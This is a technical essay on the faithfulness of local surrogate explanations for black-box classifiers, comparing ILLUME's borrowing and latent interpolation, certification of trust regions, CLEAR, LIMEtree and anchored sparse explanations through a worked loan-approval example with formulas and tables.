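Some of the LIME explanations in the comparison may therefore have been for the wrong label. The effect on LIME's scores is unclear, because neither robustness nor faithfulness measures whether an explanation supports the right label. A fairer design would test every method for agreement at x and then apply the repair to all methods or to none.

ILLUME's advantage in speed is much clearer. On the synthetic data, it took 4 to 7 milliseconds per explanation after a single training run of 8 to 15 seconds. LIME took between 3 and 28 seconds per explanation. SHAP took 0.1 seconds with four features but more than 20 seconds with 16 or more. Even counting training, ILLUME takes less total time than SHAP after about 130 explanations with four features, and from the first explanation with 16 or more. Borrowing should add little time per explanation, since it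 only requires a search through stored points and one more pass through the network.

CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a grant to apply ILLUME to pharmacology and cancer research and to extend it to images and time series. Biomedical scientists would use ILLUME's explanations to develop new hypotheses. A rule borrowed from a different patient could suggest the wrong cause, so it matters whether borrowing works in cases where the surrogate disagrees with the black box.

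### Showing the neighbour instead

Showing the neighbour to the user is a more candid way to use it. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour search over the same training data. The network makes the prediction, and the search returns a similar training case to explain it. The search takes its feature weights from the network, so it finds cases that are similar in the features that affect the network's predictions. In the paper's tests, the best method compared cases by how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

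Comparing contributions makes a big difference for Dana. The table uses the black box's SHAP contributions from the loan example, and the last column gives the straight-line distance from Dana's contributions.

| Approved applicant | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution | Distance from Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: income 4, debt 0.5 | −0.225 | 0.675 | 0 |
| Income 3, debt 0.8 | −0.225 | 0.675 | 0 |
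| Income 6, debt 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.64 |
| Income 9, debt 9 | 0.475 | −0.025 | 0.99 |

The best match is the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 0.8, whom the black box approves on the same grounds as Dana. ILLUME couldn't use this applicant, because the surrogate mislabels them too. A twin system can, because it shows the case itself and needs no explanation from a surrogate. A loan officer could tell Dana that the bank also approved someone with a lower income and a similarly small debt, which at least hints at the real reason for the approval.

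A user shown an example has to work out which of the shared features mattered, which is harder when there are 50 of them. The example may also reveal a real person's data, and finding cases by their contributions requires access to the network's internals or many queries to the black box. But the user can see when an example is a poor match, whereas nothing in a borrowed rule shows that it came from another case.

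### Certifying where an explanation applies

Borrowing assumes that an explanation remains good some distance away from the input it was made for. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, test this assumption directly. They start from an explanation of one input, x₀, that one can also apply to other inputs, as with a linear formula or a small tree. They then look for the largest box around x₀ in which the explanation still matches the black box well enough:

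maximise w such that h(e(x), b(x)) ≥ θ for every x within w of x₀ on each feature.

Here e(x) is the explanation's output at x, h measures how well that output matches the black box, and θ is the lowest acceptable quality. One stated use is to apply the same explanation throughout the box instead of producing new ones.

Nobody can query every point in a box, so their algorithm, Ecertify, samples:

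1. Check the explanation at x₀ itself. If it falls short of θ there, stop.
2. Query the black box at up to Q points in a box around x₀.
3. If all of them pass, try a larger box. If any fails, try one between the last certified size and the failure.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, return the largest box that passed.

The simplest version spreads its queries evenly. The most adaptive one starts from a set of sampled points, queries near them, and repeatedly keeps the half with the worst results, which concentrates the queries where the explanation is likely to fail.

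For even sampling, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that the estimated worst quality in the region is within ε of the true worst with probability at least

1 − exp(−Q · F),

where F is the share of the region in which quality is within ε of the worst. If quality is simply whether the labels match, F is the share of points with the wrong label. With 1,000 queries and an F of 1%, the chance of missing the problem is at most about 1 in 20,000. With an F of 0.1%, it could be as high as 37%. A small pocket of disagreement can therefore go unnoticed, and such pockets are just where disputed points tend to be.

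In the loan example, certification would rule out using the neighbour's explanation for Dana. The neighbour has an income of 6 and a debt of 0.5. If the one-question tree must match the black box's label everywhere in a box around the neighbour, the half-width can be at most 1, because a larger box includes people with incomes below 5 and debts below 1, whom the tree wrongly refuses. A box that reached Dana would need a half-width of 2. The tree would be wrong about a tenth of the applicants in that box, and 100 evenly spread queries would almost certainly find this pocket of errors.

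With an ordinary global surrogate, this happens at every disputed point. The surrogate mislabels the point by definition, so no box that contains it can meet the requirement, whichever neighbour is at the centre. ILLUME may avoid this problem, because holding W(x′) fixed turns the neighbour's explanation into a local surrogate that may label x correctly even though W(x) led to the wrong label. A bank could certify boxes around its agreeing points in advance and reuse an explanation only for disputed points that fall inside its box. It would have to query the black box many times for each box, and some applicants would still get no explanation.

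## Moving the disputed point towards its neighbour

Borrowing gives a disputed point an explanation made for another input, and if that explanation is a rule, the disputed point may not meet the rule's conditions. An appendix to the March 2026 revision of ILLUME describes a gentler repair, latent interpolation, which starts from the disputed point's own explanation and changes it only until the surrogate's label matches the black box's.

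### Two steps towards the neighbour

Write W for the disputed point's matrix and z = Wx for its latent representation. The agreeing neighbour has input x′, matrix W′ and latent representation z′ = W′x′. Piaggesi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Find x′ by the same cosine-distance search as for borrowing.
2. Split the gap between the two latent points into two parts: z′ = z + (W′ − W)x + W′(x′ − x). The first part is the effect of giving x its neighbour's matrix, and the second is the effect of then giving it the neighbour's features as well.
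3. Scale each part by its own factor: z(γ) = z + γ_W · (W′ − W)x + γ_x · W′(x′ − x).
4. Look for the factors, each above 0 and at most 1, that minimise ‖z(γ) − z‖² subject to g(z(γ)) = b(x).
5. In practice, try a grid of values. Among the pairs that produce the right label, take the one with the smallest γ_W + γ_x.

Piaggesi and colleagues derive the split in step 2 as a first-order approximation, assuming that the two inputs and their matrices are close. However, the split is exact because the last term uses the neighbour's matrix. It would be approximate only if that term used W instead.

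Because the split is exact, setting both factors to 1 makes z(γ) equal to the neighbour's own latent point z′, which the surrogate already labels correctly. Any grid that includes 1 therefore contains at least one solution, provided there is an agreeing neighbour. With ten values per factor, the search evaluates the surrogate only 100 times and never queries the black box.

### The updated explanation

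The chosen factors produce a new matrix and an offset,

W* = W + γ_W · (W′ − W) and ε = γ_x · W′(x′ − x),

so the corrected latent point is z* = W*x + ε. With a logistic surrogate, the attribution of feature j becomes

ψ*ⱼ = Σ βᵣ · W*ⱼᵣ.

With a decision tree, a latent condition lᵣ ≤ zᵣ ≤ uᵣ becomes

lᵣ − εᵣ ≤ Σ W*ⱼᵣ · xⱼ ≤ uᵣ − εᵣ.

The new matrix changes the weights in the condition, and the offset moves its thresholds. Because z* lies inside the original range, the disputed point always meets the new condition, which is an improvement on borrowed rules.

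When both factors equal 1, the attribution is the same as the borrowed one, but the rule shifts by x − x′, the difference between the disputed point and its neighbour. If the neighbour has an income of 6 and a rule of "income at least 5", a disputed applicant with an income of 4 gets "income at least 3".

### A case with two features

Suppose there is one latent feature, z, and the surrogate's log-odds are z − 1, with a positive value meaning approval. The disputed point is x = (1, 1), with a matrix of (0.4, 0.3). Its log-odds are 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the surrogate refuses it, but the black box approves it. The search finds a neighbour at (1.2, 1) with a matrix of (0.6, 0.5) and log-odds of 0.22.

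A full change of matrix adds 0.4 to z, and a full change of features adds another 0.12. The surrogate therefore approves if

0.4 · γ_W + 0.12 · γ_x > 0.3.

On a grid with steps of 0.25, nine of the 16 pairs meet this condition. These are four of them:

| γ_W | γ_x | Sum of factors | Displacement of z | Attributions | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.03 |
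| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.32 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.22 |

The grid search selects the first pair, which raises the attributions from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.55, 0.45).

The stated objective would have selected the third pair, which moves z by 0.32 instead of 0.33. The two criteria differ because the sum weights both factors equally, although a full change of matrix moves z more than three times as far here as a full change of features. The grid's criterion doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation that restores agreement, although Piaggesi and colleagues describe the result that way.

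Even the stated objective doesn't determine the attributions here, because with a single latent feature, all pairs of γ_W and γ_x that bring z to just above 1 are equally good. These pairs range from γ_W of about 0.45 with γ_x of 1 to γ_W of about 0.75 with γ_x close to zero, and the attributions range from (0.49, 0.39) to (0.55, 0.45).

### An offset that belongs to no feature

In the selected explanation, both features have the value 1, so they contribute 0.55 and 0.45. Adding these to the starting value of −1 gives zero. The offset ε = 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03 then turns the refusal into an approval. The updated attributions don't include this offset, so a user who sees only the two numbers can't see what changed the decision.

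The offset in effect raises the surrogate's starting value from −1 to −0.97 for this one input. No pair of feature weights can convey that. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out more generally that a linear model with D features has D + 1 parameters, so D scores can't summarise it. They prove that for piecewise-linear models, no method that gives one score per feature can in general have two desirable properties at once: the scores depend only on the weights and constant of the linear piece that contains the input, and the scores and the input together determine the output. For neural networks, they give the constants their own scores, and ILLUME could do the same by listing "correction: 0.03" beside the features.

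Sometimes an offset is the right correction. In the earlier example, where the surrogate has correct weights but a starting value 0.05 too low, interpolation keeps the weights and adds a constant. However, it stops as soon as the label changes, so on a fine grid it would add just over 0.03. This corrects the label but leaves the score too low.

In other cases the explanation still supports the wrong label, but the offset hides this. Take the disputed point (2, 1) from the previous section and its neighbour (3, 1), which both have the matrix (0.3, 0.2). Because the matrices are identical, moving one towards the other changes nothing, and the whole correction has to come from the features. On the grid, γ_x has to reach 0.75, which gives an offset of 0.225 and log-odds of 0.025. The attributions stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and with the starting value they still add up to −0.2, a refusal. This may be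 common, since ILLUME is trained to give nearby points similar matrices.

The grid's step size can matter too. With steps of 0.1 in the two-feature case, the pairs (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2) tie for the smallest sum. Without the offset, the first explanation adds up to 0.02, an approval, and the second to −0.02, a refusal. Whether the features support the decision then depends on how the software breaks ties.

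One could instead spread the missing amount over the features. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) describes a calibration that rescales a surrogate's SHAP values so that they add up to the forecast of the ensemble being explained. In the two-feature case, this would multiply 0.55 and 0.45 by 1.03. According to the paper itself, the method lacks strong theoretical grounding because it changes the values to fit an outcome rather than to reflect the surrogate's logic. It also fails when the values sum to zero.

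Rescaling is especially risky at disputed points. LIME's explanation for Dana was 0.64 − 0.59 (income) + 0.19 (low debt) = 0.24. To reach 1, the black box's approval, the two contributions would have to sum to 0.36 instead of −0.40, so rescaling multiplies both by −0.9, giving +0.53 for income and −0.17 for low debt. The total is now right, but both signs have flipped, so low debt, the one fact that got Dana the loan, counts against her.

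A stricter repair would fix γ_x at zero and change only the matrix. In the two-feature case, a γ_W of 1 gives attributions of 0.6 and 0.5 and log-odds of 0.1, with no offset. This repair can fail, as it does for the point whose neighbour has the same matrix, but the failure is useful because it shows that the neighbour's weights can't account for the decision either.

### Rule bounds and negative weights

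After interpolation, ILLUME's formulas for translating a latent rule into ranges for the original features are

lowerⱼ − xⱼ = max over r of (lᵣ − z*ᵣ) / W*ⱼᵣ,

upperⱼ − xⱼ = min over r of (uᵣ − z*ᵣ) / W*ⱼᵣ.

Suppose the surrogate in the two-feature case were a tree with the rule "approve if z is at least 1". The corrected point has z* = 1.03, so the bounds are 1 − 0.03/0.55, or about 0.95, for the first feature and 1 − 0.03/0.45, or about 0.93, for the second. Both are just below the disputed point's values of 1, but only because the grid overshot the threshold by 0.03, and a finer grid would shrink this margin. Such bounds depend largely on where the disputed point is and on the grid's step size.

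The formulas are correct only for positive weights. Suppose z is income minus debt, the rule is "z at least 2", and an applicant has an income of 6 and a debt of 3, so z is 3. For income, the formula gives (2 − 3) / 1 = −1, so the condition is "income at least 5", which is correct. For debt, the weight is −1 and the formula gives (2 − 3) / (−1) = +1, so the condition is "debt at least 4". The applicant fails this condition, and its inequality is reversed, since more debt lowers z. The correct condition is "debt at most 4".

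Dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so when a weight is negative, the latent lower bound gives the feature's upper bound, and vice versa. A weight of zero places no limit on the feature, so the calculation should skip zero weights. These are common in ILLUME's rules because the version that Piaggesi and colleagues prefer for trees keeps only two non-zero weights per latent feature. Interpolation can change a weight's sign, so the calculation should use the signs in W*. For example, a weight of 0.2 in W and −0.2 in W′ is zero at a γ_W of 0.5 and negative above it.

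The software may handle signs correctly even though the printed formulas don't. But in one of the paper's examples, a wine has a total sulphur value of 29, while the ILLUME rule shown with it requires at most 20.6. A sign error could cause this mismatch, and so could a rule taken from another wine.

### Dana's new rule

The one-question tree refuses Dana because her income, 4, is below 5. The tree uses the original features, so the matrix is the same for everyone and γ_W has no effect. Take the same neighbour as before, with an income of 6 and a debt of 0.5. Interpolation has to raise Dana's income in the surrogate's eyes from 4 to 5:

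4 + γ_x · (6 − 4) ≥ 5.

The smallest solution is γ_x = 0.5. The offset is 1, the threshold moves from 5 to 4, and Dana's rule becomes "if income is at least 4, approve."

Unlike the borrowed rule, this one is true of her. But is it true of the black box? The usual measure is precision, the share of inputs covered by a rule that have the label it predicts. Anchor makes precision its main requirement. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes the condition, with v for an input drawn near x,

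P(b(v) = b(x) | v meets the rule) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the tolerated share of exceptions. Guidotti and colleagues used Anchor with a required precision of 95%, and found that the rules from their own method, LORE, were about as precise without any such requirement.

Dana's rule covers the 60% of applicants with an income of at least 4. The black box approves everyone who earns 5 or more (50% of applicants) and a tenth of those who earn between 4 and 5 (another 10%), so the rule's precision is 51/60, or 85%. This overstates how reliable the rule is for Dana. The new rule adds only the applicants who earn between 4 and 5 to those the old rule covered. Dana is one of these added applicants, and the rule is right about only 10% of them.

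| Rule for approval | True of Dana | Precision | Share of applicants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least 5 (borrowed) | no | 100% | 50% |
| Income at least 4 (interpolated) | yes | 85% | 60% |
| Debt at most 1 | yes | 100% | 10% |
| Income exactly 4 and debt exactly 0.5 | yes | 100% | almost none |

The rule in the last row, which *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) calls the trivial rule, fixes every feature at the explained input's own value. It has no exceptions, but it is long and applies to nobody else. The paper looks for the shortest rules that hold without exception, and reports that Anchor's rules often fail this test. "Debt at most 1" passes, but shifting the point cannot change a question about income into one about debt.

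The new threshold of 4 is simply Dana's income. If a disputed applicant has an income of t and the grid is fine enough, the rule is "income at least t" and its precision is

(5 + 0.1 · (5 − t)) / (10 − t).

For an income of 2 this is 66%. For an income of 0 it is 55%, which is the black box's approval rate for everyone, so the rule is uninformative. Repaired rules become less informative the further the surrogate is from approving the person.

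*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that exceptions can make a rule uninformative, meaning that it doesn't narrow down what the black box could be. This can happen when a rule's precision is below 1 and the black box may be a decision tree of any size. A perfect rule that covers more than a negligible share of inputs is always informative, because it fixes the black box's behaviour throughout a region. Imperfect rules can also be informative if the size of the tree is limited. An average of 85% doesn't show where the exceptions are, and most of the people just like Dana are exceptions.

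Good results for surrogate rules in general don't apply to these shifted ones. On 100 test inputs, State and colleagues found that rules from REASONX's surrogate trees had higher precision and coverage on average than Anchor's. But REASONX may return no rule when the tree doesn't classify the input confidently enough. Latent interpolation, by contrast, produces rules only for inputs that the surrogate gets wrong, where its logic is least reliable. It would be better to test these rules by querying the black box in the added strip alone. Twenty applicants with incomes between 4 and 5 would usually be enough to show the rule fails there.

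The counterfactual for Dana's new rule is also wrong. The rule suggests that she would lose the loan if her income fell below 4, but the black box would still approve her. ILLUME's procedure for counterfactuals doesn't mention the correction. It starts from training inputs whose surrogate label differs from that of the input being explained. If it uses the tree's original refusal as her label, it will show Dana how to get a loan that the black box already approves.

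### Agreement that cannot fail

Suppose someone replaced the tree with an absurd one that approves applicants at least 170 cm tall. The black box approves a disputed applicant of 165 cm, and the nearest agreeing neighbour is 175 cm tall. Interpolation sets γ_x to 0.5 and produces the rule "if height is at least 165 cm, approve." The rule's label now matches the black box's, although the black box does not use height.

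Any surrogate passes this way if it correctly labels at least one stored input of each class. Agreement after the repair is therefore no evidence that the surrogate has captured the black box's reasons, while agreement before the repair is at least weak evidence, since the surrogate could have got the label wrong. If a company reported 100% fidelity after interpolation, the figure would only reflect its repair procedure, and the rate before the repair would be much more useful to its customers.

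Restoring the label shows only that the surrogate's logic can lead to the black box's decision after a correction of known size, and that a repaired rule no longer contradicts the decision or excludes the person it is for. For attributions, even this holds only if the display includes the offset.

The size of the correction works as a measure of trust in the surrogate if the only error is in the starting value. Otherwise, a surrogate that needs only a small correction can still be wrong about the reason for a decision. For example, an applicant with an income of 4.99 and a debt of 0.5 needs a correction of just 0.01. The black box approves this applicant because of the low debt, as it does Dana, but the repaired rule is still about income.

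Piaggesi and colleagues report no separate results for latent interpolation. ILLUME's correctness scores on the synthetic classifiers are the same in the revision as in the April 2025 version, which describes only borrowing, so they probably don't reflect interpolation. The before-and-after comparison that would test borrowing could also test interpolation.

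## Forcing agreement at the explained point

Borrowing and latent interpolation start from a surrogate that has already given the wrong label. Anchoring prevents the error by requiring the fitted surrogate to match the black box at the explained input, g(x) = b(x). Every anchored explanation is therefore valid in the minimal sense. But many surrogates meet this constraint, so it isn't enough to ensure a good one.

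### Local accuracy in SHAP

In a full SHAP explanation, the starting value and the feature contributions add up to b(x), a property known as local accuracy. SHAP reveals features one at a time. In any order, the output begins at the starting value and ends at b(x), so the changes add up to the difference between the two. Averaging the changes over the orders keeps that total.

This argument works for any black box, even without the averaging. For Dana, either order of income and debt gives contributions with the right total, although whether income appears to matter depends on the order. Local accuracy is therefore a check on the total, not on how SHAP divides it.

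It also needs every feature, and LEAF's tests showed that a shortened explanation can support the wrong label. This can happen even when each omitted contribution is small. If the black box gives an applicant 0.6 and the display omits 30 contributions of 0.01 each, the remaining numbers add up to 0.3, which would mean a refusal. The total can also be too high. Without income's contribution of −0.225, Dana's explanation adds up to 1.225.

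Deleting contributions after the calculation breaks the equality because the remaining contributions stay the same. A short explanation can keep the equality only if the method enforces it while choosing the features and their weights.

### A regression through the explained point

In *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) force the surrogate to match the black box at x, using a method called CLEAR. They had found that the score from LIME's surrogate was often far from the black box's score at x. For a random forest trained on the Iris flower measurements, the two differed by more than 0.4 in about 20% of explanations. LIME displays the surrogate's weights but not its score, so users could not have noticed the error.

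CLEAR works as follows:

1. Change one feature of x at a time, querying the black box, until the label flips. This gives the true distance to the boundary along each feature.
2. Generate 50,000 synthetic inputs and label them with the black box.
3. Select about 200 of them near x, balanced between the classes, so that they cover the ground between x and the boundary.
4. Fit a regression that has to pass through x.
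5. Use the regression to estimate the distances from step 1, and report the errors.

The constraint in step 4 amounts to writing the surrogate as

g(v) = b(x) + Σ wⱼ · (vⱼ − xⱼ).

At v = x every bracket is zero, so g(x) = b(x) whatever the weights are. This also works if the regression includes squares and products of features, as CLEAR's can, or if it predicts log-odds instead of probabilities.

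A worked example in the paper confirms the guarantee, apart from a misprint. A neural network gives a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. With the patient's blood pressure filled in, CLEAR's log-odds are

1.73 · glucose − 0.31 · glucose² − 0.04,

where glucose is on a standardised scale. The patient's value of 0.537 gives log-odds of 0.80 and a probability of 0.69, as it should. (The equation first appears with a plus sign before the squared term, which would give 0.73.) According to the regression, the diagnosis would change at a glucose value of 0.025. The true value was −0.020, so the error was only 0.045.

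Passing through x does not guarantee such a good estimate. For another patient, with a probability of 0.72, the regression put the boundary at a glucose value of −0.72, but the actual boundary was at −1.08, so lowering glucose to −0.72 would not have changed the diagnosis.

White and d'Avila Garcez count an estimate as faithful if its error is below 0.25. They also tried adding the boundary points from step 1 to the training data with ten times the usual weight. The table gives the percentage of faithful estimates.

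| Data set | CLEAR | CLEAR with boundary points | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 80 | 80 | 26 |
| Iris | 80 | 99.8 | 30 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 57 | 77 | 20 |
| Credit default | 39 | 55 | 12 |
| Breast cancer | 54 | 81 | 14 |

The middle column makes the regression look better than it is, because it tests the regression on points it was trained to fit. The first column is a fairer comparison, and CLEAR still does about three to four times as well as LIME there. Much of this advantage probably comes from the balanced sample and the squared terms. The best evidence on anchoring itself is a run on the Adult data without the constraint. Its regression labelled 98% of inputs correctly, but only 59% of its estimates were faithful, compared with 80% for the best configuration.

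### What the constraint does to the other weights

In the loan example, anchoring makes the counterfactual worse. The least-squares surrogate gives Dana a score of 0.54, and the black box's output is 1. Refitting it to all applicants with the requirement that it equal 1 at Dana gives

g = 1 + 0.119 · (income − 4) − 0.098 · (debt − 0.5).

A cruder method keeps the old weights and raises the starting value until Dana scores 1. The last two columns show the debt at which each model would start to reject Dana, and how many applicants it labels the same way as the black box.

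| Model | Dana's score | Weight of debt | Refuses Dana above a debt of | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 1 | – | 1 | 100% |
| Least squares | 0.54 | −0.027 | 1.9 | 92% |
| Refitted through Dana | 1 | −0.098 | 5.6 | 82% |
| Starting value raised | 1 | −0.027 | never | 66% |

Refitting more than triples the weight of debt, the feature that got Dana the loan, but the surrogate now implies that she could borrow more than five times the true limit. The black box outputs only labels, so it gives Dana a 1 even though she is close to the boundary. The refitted line must equal 1 at her point, so it doesn't fall to 0.5 until well past the true limit.

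To be valid, the surrogate only has to be on the right side of the cut-off at x, and the ordinary least-squares surrogate already was. When the black box returns only labels, a constraint such as g(x) ≥ ½ would guarantee the right label without assuming how far x is from the boundary. CLEAR largely avoids the problem because it uses the black box's probabilities and fits the regression to points near the boundary.

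### Trees with a leaf for every pattern

A surrogate tree can match the black box at more than the explained point. *LIMEtree* (2020) replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a tree that predicts several classes at once. Separate explanations of each class can give conflicting evidence, whereas a single tree applies the same tests to all of them. Under certain conditions, the tree can also reach full fidelity, meaning it reproduces the black box on every input the surrogate can represent.

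Like LIME, LIMEtree describes a picture by which of its d segments are visible, so there are 2^d possible patterns. The guarantee holds if the training set contains every pattern and the tree grows until each pattern has its own leaf, because each leaf can then store the black box's exact output. This takes 1,024 queries and as many leaves for ten segments, and over a million of each for 20.

Agreement at x alone takes far fewer questions. The original picture, x, is the pattern with every segment visible, and at most d questions separate it from all the others. But if the tree needs all d questions, the rule for x is that every segment is visible. This is the trivial rule again, which is true only of x.

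The guarantee also requires each pattern to correspond to exactly one input. This holds for images, provided that hidden segments always get the same fill, and for text with words removed. It fails for tabular data, where a pattern records only which bins the features fall into. At LIME's default settings, the black box refuses most of the people who share Dana's bins. A tree that uses only the bins must give Dana the same score as the rest of the group, however deep it is, and the best single score for the group is a refusal.

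### Short explanations with an exact total

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) combine anchoring with a strict limit on length. They describe inputs by yes-or-no features, coded +1 and −1, and code a classifier's labels in the same way, so the cut-off is zero. An explanation of b(x) is a list of weights w that satisfies two conditions:

- w · x = b(x), so the contributions add up exactly to the black box's output;
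- at most k of the weights are non-zero.

The intercept is the weight of a feature that is always +1, and it counts towards k.

In one example with a numerical output, a bank charges 8% interest to a customer who has a low debt ratio but has had credit for less than ten years. With k = 2, the low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and the short credit history contributes +11. Unlike the contributions in a truncated SHAP explanation, these two add up to the full 8%.

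Since many explanations meet both conditions, Koriche and colleagues need a way to choose among them. Call an input z a lookalike of x if the explanation gives both the same score, w · z = w · x. The relevance error is the average, over the lookalikes in a neighbourhood of x, of

¼ · (b(z) − b(x))².

With labels of +1 and −1, each term is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match, so the relevance error is the share of lookalikes that the black box labels differently from x. If the explanation for an approved applicant cites a high income and a low debt ratio, and the black box refuses 2% of applicants with both, the relevance error is 0.02.

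The neighbourhood comes from flipping each feature of x independently with probability e^(−σ) / (1 + e^(−σ)). At σ = 0 this probability is 50%, so every combination of features is equally likely. It falls to about 27% at σ = 1 and 12% at σ = 2.

We can write Dana's approval using two features, "income at least 5" (−1 for her) and "debt at most 1" (+1). The table compares three single-weight explanations, with σ = 1. The fidelity error is the average of ¼ · (w · z − b(z))² over the whole neighbourhood, including points that are not lookalikes.

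| Explanation of the approval | Weight | Relevance error | Fidelity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her debt is low | +1 on "debt at most 1" | 0% | 7% |
| No feature, only an intercept | +1 on the intercept | 20% | 20% |
| Her income is low | −1 on "income at least 5" | 27% | 47% |

All three add up to exactly 1, so they are all anchored, but one is correct, one gives no reason, and one is absurd. Ranking them by relevance error gives a sensible order, which anchoring alone cannot do.

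The figures still depend on the neighbourhood. An explanation based on Dana's low income has a relevance error of 27% in this neighbourhood, but the black box refuses 90% of the applicants in the loan example with an income below 5. The random flips keep Dana's low debt 73% of the time, although only a tenth of applicants have low debt.

### From relevance error to fidelity error

Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally very difficult. With 100 features and k = 5, there are about 75 million possible feature sets, and evaluating even one requires counting over exponentially many inputs. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, well beyond ordinary hard search problems. They instead minimise the fidelity error, which they can estimate by sampling.

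The substitution is justified by a short proof, in which R is the relevance error and F the fidelity error:

1. Every lookalike z has the score w · z = w · x, and anchoring makes this equal to b(x).
2. Among lookalikes, comparing b(z) with b(x) is therefore the same as comparing it with the explanation's own score. So R is just the explanation's average error on the lookalikes.
3. The lookalikes' share of the total error can't exceed F. Their average error is therefore at most F divided by the probability of drawing a lookalike.
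4. Any input that matches x on the k features in the explanation is a lookalike. The chance of drawing such a match is at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

Together these steps give

R ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F.

For k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.79 at σ = 1 and 1.89 at σ = 2. R cannot exceed 1, so a factor of 32 is useless unless the fidelity error is below about 3%.

The bound guarantees that a low fidelity error implies a low relevance error, but not the converse. An explanation can be perfect on its lookalikes and poor elsewhere, and a search by fidelity may miss it.

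### An exact algorithm and a fast one

Both algorithms draw a sample from the neighbourhood, query the black box for its outputs, and minimise the average squared error under the two conditions.

The exact algorithm uses a mixed-integer solver. Each feature j has a binary variable uⱼ, and the constraint −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ forces the feature's weight wⱼ to zero when uⱼ is 0. At most k of these variables may be 1. The solver rules out whole groups of feature sets at a time until it proves that no remaining set can improve on the best solution found. This takes exponential time in the worst case.

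The fast algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, starts with the entire prediction on the intercept and then repeats two steps:

1. Adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
2. Replace the result with the closest list of weights that has at most k non-zero entries and the right total.

In the second step, the algorithm spreads any shortfall equally among the contributions of the k chosen features. For example, if two contributions of 0.5 and 0.3 have to add up to 1, they become 0.6 and 0.4. Every intermediate result is also anchored, so the user can stop at any time and still have a valid explanation.

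The theoretical guarantees are loose. For k = 5 and σ = 1, they allow the fast algorithm's error on the sample to be about 516 times the best possible, plus a small tolerance. For 100 features, guaranteeing that the exact algorithm's sampling error stays within 0.1 takes 2.9 million samples. Koriche and colleagues found that a few thousand samples were enough, and that the fast algorithm was never more than 6% worse than the exact one.

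### Results against LIME and MAPLE

Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 data sets, eight for classification and eight for regression. They explained ten inputs from each, or 160 inputs, using k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. The comparison included LIME and MAPLE. MAPLE fits a linear surrogate and weights each sample by how often the trees of a random forest put it in the same leaf as x.

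LIME's surrogate failed to match the black box's output on all 160 inputs. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on the medical charges data set to 0.783 on the Nomao data set. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was above 1. Since the labels are −1 and +1, a gap that large means the surrogate's output was either on the wrong side of zero or overshot the black box's label by more than 1. So up to 9% of LIME's explanations of labels were probably for the wrong label. MAPLE failed to match the output in 84% of all tasks. It also doesn't limit the length of its explanations, which used about 600 weights on average on the data set with the most features.

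The table compares LIME with the exact algorithm on fresh samples. Lower is better.

| Data set | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
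| Speed dating | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.257 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME usually had the lower fidelity error, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 data sets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. The consistency across data sets is much more convincing than any single row, which is weak evidence because it rests on ten inputs whose results varied widely. On COMPAS, for example, the anchored explanations' relevance error averaged 0.070 with a spread of 0.130.

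More samples did not help LIME. On the four data sets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, anchored explanations fitted to 100 samples had a lower relevance error than LIME explanations fitted to 100,000.

The bound held for the anchored explanations, whose relevance error was never more than 1.95 times their fidelity error, well below the theoretical limit of 4.79. At σ = 1, though, the bound is a weak guarantee for an individual user. For credit approval it guarantees only that the relevance error is below 0.51, when the measured value was 0.007, and for Nomao it guarantees nothing. LIME's ratio reached 5.22 on the cancer data, exceeding that limit, which shows that the bound depends on anchoring.

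The fast algorithm took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation, even with 1,652 features, although it ran on a graphics processor and the exact solver did not. Within its two-minute limit, the solver proved its answer was the best on every task with up to 69 features, but on only two of the 60 tasks with 149 or more.

The neighbourhoods in these tests were unrealistic. Koriche and colleagues turned each numerical attribute into four features, one for each quarter of its range. A real house has exactly one of its four "age" features switched on, but flipping features independently can put it in two age groups or in none. At σ = 1, only about 40% of samples have exactly one feature switched on for a given attribute. The California housing data have eight such attributes, so fewer than one sample in 1,000 describes a possible house. The methods were compared on the same samples, so the comparison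 is fair, but the error rates may differ considerably on real inputs.

### Why a lower average error can go with worse reasons

Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's advantage in fidelity to its errors at x. The advantage correlated strongly with these errors across tasks (r = 0.92) and vanished where LIME came close to b(x). This makes sense because LIME can choose from a larger set of surrogates, including all those that are wrong about x.

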